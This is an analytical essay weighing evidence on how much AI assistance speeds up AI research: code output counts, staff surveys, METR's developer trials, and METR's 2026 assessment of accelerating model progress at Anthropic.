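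Code output could not rise eightfold if code were unable to substitute for other work (σ = 0). Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each used to take half of a researcher's time. A researcher who could code instantly would then finish twice as many projects and write twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that code is replacing other work, as when someone runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or that projects now contain more code than they need. Kwa's estimate assumes that code is replacing other work, and critics mainly object that much of the extra code is unnecessary.

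Some of the eightfold rise in code output may reflect AI writing longer code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which corresponds to an uplift of about 2.1. Kwa doubts the correction should be much bigger. Anthropic's code output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters even though the newer models weren't much wordier.

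People also produce code they barely need, because writing it now takes so little effort. At METR, Kwa has seen staff build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one check. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It could fall further if researchers write code partly because they enjoy it, because how they spend their time would then no longer reflect what helps the research.

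Nate Rush, one of those at METR who disagree with Kwa, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions whom the average covers. Anthropic divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so the figure could change as different people start or stop coding.

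Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a central estimate. One reason is that the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Rush's objections seem strong enough that 2 shouldn't be treated as a floor, but they don't show that the uplift is small.

Research also needs compute, so even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up researchers' work would overstate its effect on research as a whole. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher: if compute stays the same, the overall pace of research is multiplied by the labour uplift raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. The eightfold rise in code is therefore consistent with Anthropic's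 statement in April 2026 that the acceleration from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

### Asking the staff

Surveys avoid some of the problems with counting lines of code, because respondents can judge how much of the code was useful. Anthropic has surveyed its staff several times, and the gains they report have risen steeply.

| When | Who answered | Reported productivity, relative to no AI |
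|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times |
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 staff, about Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, about Claude Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff voting in informal polls, about the best internal model | Average about 12 times |

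Staff in the first survey told Anthropic they used Claude in 60% of their work. Anthropic also found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in that study were small fixes that people would typically have put off. This was an early sign of the low-priority work that makes later gains hard to interpret. The October 2026 figure comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article about METR's assessment of Anthropic, that METR treated the figure as very loose evidence.

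Each poll asked a different group about a different model, so the answers don't form a single series. The October figure is also an average, which a few enthusiasts can raise much more easily than a median. The February answers ranged from 1.3 to 8 for the same model, which suggests that people either had very different experiences or understood the question differently.

Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on whether people are thinking of speed or value. Suppose a researcher has AI build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. The work went sixteen times as fast, but if the researcher would never have spent two days on a dashboard, it can't have been worth two days of work. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April mainly about how much more value they created with AI, and Kwa puts the typical answer at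 around twofold. Anthropic's March poll dealt with the same problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

METR (2026) estimated time savings without relying on self-reports, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher who did the analysis regards these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The figures cover only tasks that people gave to Claude Code, and any errors in the language model's estimates would affect them.

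People can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic cites METR's research on such overestimates as one reason to think the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than the fourfold uplift its staff reported. Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with coding agents than those developers had, so the trial doesn't show that they are equally mistaken. But they couldn't know from practice alone how long a task would have taken without AI.

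### The survey in the February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was that month's survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR accepted the conclusion in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but thought the survey gave little support for it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen that answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

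The survey's framing may have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey would be a main input in deciding whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 staff at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up only with those five. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but people may be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

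Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted the missing answer as a no. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped this point from an updated version of its review. METR considered the small sample, the framing and the follow-ups minor problems, and the 50% option and people's poor judgement of AI's effect on their work more serious ones. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this mostly on outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research.

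METR also thought the threshold Anthropic had asked about was too high. Progress could speed up enormously without research being fully automated, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Staff could truthfully report that the model was no substitute for a colleague even while it greatly accelerated their work.

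The median February answer, a doubling of productivity, is also hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's estimate. In a podcast interview that month, Anthropic's chief executive put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. Under Greenblatt's rule, a real doubling of individual productivity would speed up company progress by about 46%. Either the staff were overestimating, or Amodei was being cautious, or less of the individual gain carries over to company progress than the rule predicts. A survey of individuals can't establish which explanation is correct.

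The records show that coding agents have changed how these companies work. Output per engineer rose eightfold after four flat years, which would be hard to explain otherwise, even if half of the new code is padding. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain, since reasonable changes to Kwa's assumptions move the estimate of researcher uplift from 1.6 to 4. The records also can't show whether the models are improving any faster, because researchers could write more code and run more experiments without finding more improvements.

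## How much faster do people work with AI in controlled trials?

People who say AI has doubled their productivity are estimating how long their work would have taken without it. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who works with AI, or which tasks people do with it, and compare how long the work takes. METR ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025, when coding tools were far weaker than they are now. Its result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects working speed, but it is still the clearest evidence of how badly people can judge AI's effect on their own work.

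### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, aiming for tasks of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI.

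The trial randomized tasks rather than developers, so every developer worked both with and without AI, and a few unusually fast developers could not distort the comparison. It also fixed the tasks before randomizing them, which avoided a problem with earlier field experiments. Those experiments had reported gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code or completed changes, which can rise because people write longer code or split their work into smaller pieces. Laboratory experiments also avoided it by setting exercises, but the exercises, such as writing a very basic web server, were much easier than most real work and probably resembled a lot of the models' training data.

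The measure was the proportional change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed, and took 19% longer when they could use it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long they would take without AI. METR (2026) gives the slowdown a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The trial is therefore decent evidence of a slowdown, though it doesn't measure its size precisely.

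The trial measured the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. Developers who used AI only when it saved time would not have been slowed down by having the option. So the slowdown means that developers misjudged when to use AI, or that they sometimes preferred an easier way of working to a faster one, and some did say that working with AI took less effort.

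The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, so a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes rather than the 80 they estimated. Experts' forecasts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists predicting 38%. The developers' error was specific to AI's effect, because they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

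Becker and colleagues used screen recordings to see where the extra time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. Of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, the researchers found evidence for five: overoptimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI lacked. The evidence for any one cause is weak because it comes from small subsets of the data. Still, unwritten standards seem to have remained a problem for later models. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent agents' fixes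 that passed the tests on SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark.

Inexperience with Cursor, a common objection, does not seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The narrow setting is a stronger reason not to generalise. The trial had only sixteen developers, and they knew their code so well that they had unusually little to gain from an assistant. Becker and colleagues thought the same tools might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

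### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks, again with AI allowed or forbidden at random. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that the data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect. The table shows the raw estimates, where a negative change means AI saved time.

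| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

The estimate for the returning developers went from a slowdown in the first trial to a speed-up of about the same size in the second. But both intervals for the second trial include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps the one from the first trial.

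The trial broke down mainly because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant giving up AI for half of their tasks. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it, in case they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

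An invented example shows how much held-back tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two. With AI, all ten would take 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 5%.

Developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of these tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the remaining ones made work without AI look faster than it was. Other developers had trouble saying how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran. An hour spent supervising three agents could count as an hour or twenty minutes for each task, and this choice could change the result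 from a slowdown to a large speed-up.

METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the speed-up, partly because developers in the second trial held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. That seems right, but developers' expectations were badly wrong in the first trial, so the tasks they held back may not be the ones AI would have helped with most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, offers some support for METR's view. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had predicted would be much quicker with AI. The predictions therefore seem to have been somewhat informative in the second trial, and the tasks held back would probably have shown larger gains than the ones submitted. The trial has no data on those tasks, so the size of the difference is unknown.

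METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the follow-up as a sign that recent models "cause material acceleration". This conclusion depends on the direction of the bias and on what developers said in interviews, as well as on the raw numbers, which would not justify it alone. METR itself calls the data very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown.

### Estimates without a control group

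If people won't work without AI, researchers can try to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. Amy Deng did this in the METR analysis of colleagues' Claude Code transcripts, which put the time savings at about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. Both of the times being compared are uncertain. Deng measured the time people spent by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message, so long stretches of reading the agent's output could go uncounted. A language model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand, and Deng checked its estimates against 34 made by people. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of theirs, and more often too long than too short.

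Savings on coding also overstate the gain across a whole working day. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings, the day produces what would have been 20 hours of work, a 2.5-fold gain. Some of the work also had little value. In a sample of eight code changes by one colleague, almost half of the estimated time needed to do the work by hand was for work the colleague would not have done without AI.

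In the transcripts, the person who saved the most time ran an average of at least 2.3 agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. METR's trials were badly designed to detect the benefit of working this way, because timing one task after another misses most of it. But the comparison rests on one unusual person, who may also have used the extra agents for less important jobs.

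Epoch AI applied the same method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced work estimated to take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody can do that much by hand in a day, so this would be strong evidence of a speed-up if the estimates are accurate. But they could be three times too long, which is within the range of error that Deng found, and 24 estimated hours would then be eight hours of actual work, an ordinary working day.

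METR's other substitute was its survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, which should discount quick but unimportant jobs, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, it asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

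People find the value questions harder to answer, and two that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, which METR thinks may be because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample may also lean towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

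Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be correct, because the respondents and the developers in the trial were different people with different jobs. But the developers also remembered a gain, even though AI had slowed them down.

### Comparing two models on one task

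In November 2026, METR tried a design that didn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes the pilot, which randomly assigned each participant to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5. Every participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use, so the task is a small piece of real AI research.

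Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached after eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Since everyone got a capable model and the researchers picked the task, nobody had a reason to drop out or withhold the tasks best suited to AI. But a person can't do the same task twice without remembering the solution, so this design has to randomize people instead of tasks. Differences in skill between the two groups then add noise that the 2025 trial mostly avoided.

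The figure of 1.8 is the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. The uplift from Fable 5 over no AI would be 1.8 times the uplift from Opus 4.6, which METR's pilot did not measure. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast at this task, the uplift from Fable 5 would be 3.6. If it made no difference, the uplift would be 1.8, and if it slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, about 1.5. The pilot can show how fast the benefit grows from one model to the next, which is closer to the question of whether AI's help is compounding.

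The result also depends on the point at which the groups are compared. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped improving after five hours, Fable 5's real advantage would be 5/4.4, or about 1.1. Comparing at eight hours is right only if that group was still making progress at the end. The clock also counted active human time, so a model that can work longer unattended would score well even if the job took just as long from start to finish.

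Script optimisation is also the kind of well-specified task that suits AI. Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable to the newer model. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code switched to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a study of this episode by Yining Hua of Harvard. Losing Fable 5 barely changed how much of the developers' work was merged into their projects, while first adopting a coding agent had made a much larger difference. This does not contradict METR's pilot, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and the amount of work merged also depends on how quickly other people review it.

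### From single tasks to a whole laboratory

Trials of individual tasks leave out, among other things, the time that colleagues spend on review. In the 2025 trial, developers reported the time they spent on a task before and after review, but the reviewer was usually someone else, whose time was not counted. That time matters in a company, because a team is no faster if one developer saves an hour and a colleague has to work an extra hour as a result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks software teams. Individual developers kept their gains from AI, but review time and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains.

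Trials also leave out competition for experiment compute and duplicated work among researchers. If two people independently find the same way to speed up a training script, both have done well on the task, but the laboratory benefits only once.

Trials can also miss benefits. Fixing the tasks in advance prevents people from padding their output, but it also excludes projects that are only worth trying when AI reduces the work involved. A researcher who can test twenty ideas in a week may plan the week differently from one who can test two, and a trial that only timed the original two would miss that change. The trials also did not cover staff at the leading companies, who use agents all day and have stronger, unreleased models. They mostly studied open-source developers using public tools.

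Researchers can't solve this by running the same experiment on whole companies, because no leading AI company will agree to be randomly assigned to work without AI for a year. Evaluators instead have to infer how fast a company would have moved without AI. METR attempted this at Anthropic in October 2026 with access to confidential evidence, but found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

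## Is progress at a leading company speeding up, and is AI the cause?

Counts of code and timed tasks measure how much work people do, but METR went to Anthropic to find out whether the models themselves were improving faster. It concluded that they were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the speed-up but can see very little of the evidence that AI caused it.

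### What METR had access to

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Together they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

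Brinsa reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR worked from records and interviews, neither asking for nor receiving access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Some disagreed, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement was based on everything the team saw, including confidential evidence, so it draws on more than the benchmark estimate that METR could publish.

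### Estimating a change of pace

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indexes of this kind typically come from a statistical model of test scores, in which each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty. Epoch AI uses this version for an index of mathematics benchmarks:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−q(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and q is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The analyst finds the values that best match the recorded scores and plots each model's ability against its date.

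A simple way to look for a change of pace is to fit a straight line that may bend at a chosen date, T:

score = A + m × t + k × max(0, t − T)

The score grows by m points a year before the break at time T and by m + k points a year afterwards, so the speed-up is (m + k)/m. METR put the break at October 2025 and found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

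The size of the speed-up depends on the earlier pace as much as on the recent one. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. Anthropic's own fit to eight models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, had given 13.6 points a year. Progress would be 2.1 times as fast as that baseline, but 1.45 times as fast as a baseline of 20. METR acknowledges that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

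The choice of scale matters too, because ability has no natural unit. Suppose three successive models answer 50%, 73% and 88% of a set of questions correctly. Progress slows when measured in percentage points, from a gain of 23 to a gain of 15, but it is steady when measured with the formula above, where, with q = 1, each step is worth almost exactly one unit of ability. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't include this variation, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range is the better guide to how much the benchmarks establish by themselves, and a speed-up of 1.1, at its lower end, is barely an acceleration.

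### Unreleased models and other companies

Judging only by public models, a sceptic could say that Anthropic had built one unusually good model without speeding up overall. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1.0 point above that trend, which was within the margin of error.

A single jump in scores can look like faster progress for a while. At 13.6 points a year, Anthropic would have gained 6.8 points in the six months from October 2025. Adding a jump of 5.8 points brings the total to 12.6, which looks like a pace of 25 points a year. But if nothing else had changed, the gain after a full year would be only 19.4 points. Telling a jump from a lasting change in pace therefore requires scores from later models, and METR had them for several that Anthropic had not released. METR dated each by the day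 most employees could use it.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single jump as the explanation. dprkay agrees that a jump alone no longer fits, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. On this reading, progress still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are other versions of public ones, because they have the same dates and score within two points of them. If so, they are not fully independent evidence.

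METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the Anthropic-only figure more trustworthy. The rest of the industry had already sped up during METR's baseline period, so the combined trend had less room to accelerate again.

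### Acceleration in public data

Epoch AI had noticed that earlier speed-up, finding that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought and are trained with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models.

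Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more formal test, run in April 2026 on four measures of progress. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions of later data, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months. This test is harder than fitting a line to existing results, because a flexible curve can fit random noise in old data, but that doesn't help it predict new data.

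Progress had sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons and the index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these measures best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate. It also checked that more frequent releases had not just made progress look faster, by repeating the test with values filled in for the days between releases.

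The fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, this result is a reason to doubt that the speed-up extends to every kind of work. Progress accelerated in mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a program can check the answers.

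These tests mainly concern a break in 2024, a year before the one at Anthropic, so they neither confirm nor refute METR's result. But they show that the pace can roughly double without much help from AI, since coding agents were still weak in 2024.

Growth rates measured over a few months are also very uncertain. In Epoch AI's table of record scores, the best result rose from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 17 points a year. But each score has a confidence interval several points wide. The rate is under 8 points a year if measured from the top of the first interval to the bottom of the second, and 26 if measured from the bottom of the first to the top of the second. Those are extreme cases, but a few months of records could still hide a large change of pace or suggest one that never happened.

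### Why Anthropic sped up

More training compute makes better models, so compute could also explain the acceleration, but only if it had started growing faster. If a company triples its training compute every year, compute contributes the same amount to each year's gain on a logarithmic scale. METR saw Anthropic's figures and said it could "confidently" rule out this explanation, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

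Mythos's jump could still be a one-off effect of its size. Leaked material described it as the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus, which would help explain why it jumped ahead while Opus 4.7 stayed near the old trend. A larger model would raise one point on the graph, though, and later models would drift back towards the old slope unless compute kept growing faster.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, or 40% of the total pace. METR calls the figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

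Anthropic had the money to hire. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that the gains in Mythos came from human research, not AI. A model takes months to build, so most of the work behind Mythos was done before Mythos could help. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model's arrival inside the company and any effect on later models.

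In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's recent speed-up may be the same kind of gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. The industry's 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, since Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025, was about the same size, and is visible in Epoch AI's public scores, so each company has doubled its pace once. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should be explained differently.

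METR's finding about compute does not resolve this, because a company can shift compute to a different kind of training without increasing the total any faster. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but so did OpenAI's, so that does not resolve it either. METR received data on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each type of training, so its staff could check the idea against evidence that readers don't have. The public data fit either explanation, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

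### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. In exchange, METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. The published assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

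The reason for the redactions is plausible, since competitors would want evidence of what makes research faster. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but it saw only the data Anthropic provided, which could have been unrepresentative. Publishing the confidential evidence might not have settled the argument, because even METR found much of it ambiguous.

The timing also raises the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to please investors, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, possibly in the largest offering ever. But its incentives were mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, and a finding that AI is speeding up its own development invites regulation. In August, the company had also publicly described a smaller acceleration than METR thought was occurring, which would be odd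 if it was trying to exaggerate.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the benchmark evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal that a program or another model can grade. METR says it may be overstating the acceleration for that reason. A model could improve twice as fast at such tasks and no faster at choosing a research direction. Benchmarks are also saturating, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' abilities are getting harder to measure. Saturation would normally hide an acceleration, because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve its score. It also makes the index depend on fewer, harder tests, and therefore on the assumptions about difficulty that moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9.

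### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

In the earlier example, a company's training compute triples each year and its multipliers grow fourfold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two years' growth into one, or 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If training compute still only triples, the multipliers have to grow 48-fold, which is about 2.8 times as fast as fourfold growth on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts this factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

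Finding multipliers takes experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function that gives the two equal weight, so if compute is constant, research effort grows with the square root of labour. Making research two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times the labour. The table, which also holds experiment compute constant, shows that this requirement changes a great deal with the weight given to labour.

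| Weight of labour | Labour needed for research to go twice as fast | Labour needed for three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |

Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb corresponds to 0.55, and the spending of AI companies suggests about one third. If compute were a hard bottleneck, no amount of labour could make software improve 2.8 times as fast. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would only double research effort, which isn't enough either. So if METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, and experiment compute didn't also start growing faster, compute holds research back less than the most pessimistic estimates suggest.

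Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. With the earlier example's β of 0.7, one extra doubling of software quality raises the labour needed about 2.6-fold, so an initial fourfold requirement becomes more than tenfold. Cotra estimates "maybe" tenfold, but considers substantially more or less plausible. A tenfold uplift would be like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day, and Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that by hiring, however many people it added.

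The tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls, but those polls are too loose to confirm it. Other estimates are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from earlier in 2026, does the same calculation in reverse, starting with engineers working 1.6 times as fast and concluding that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

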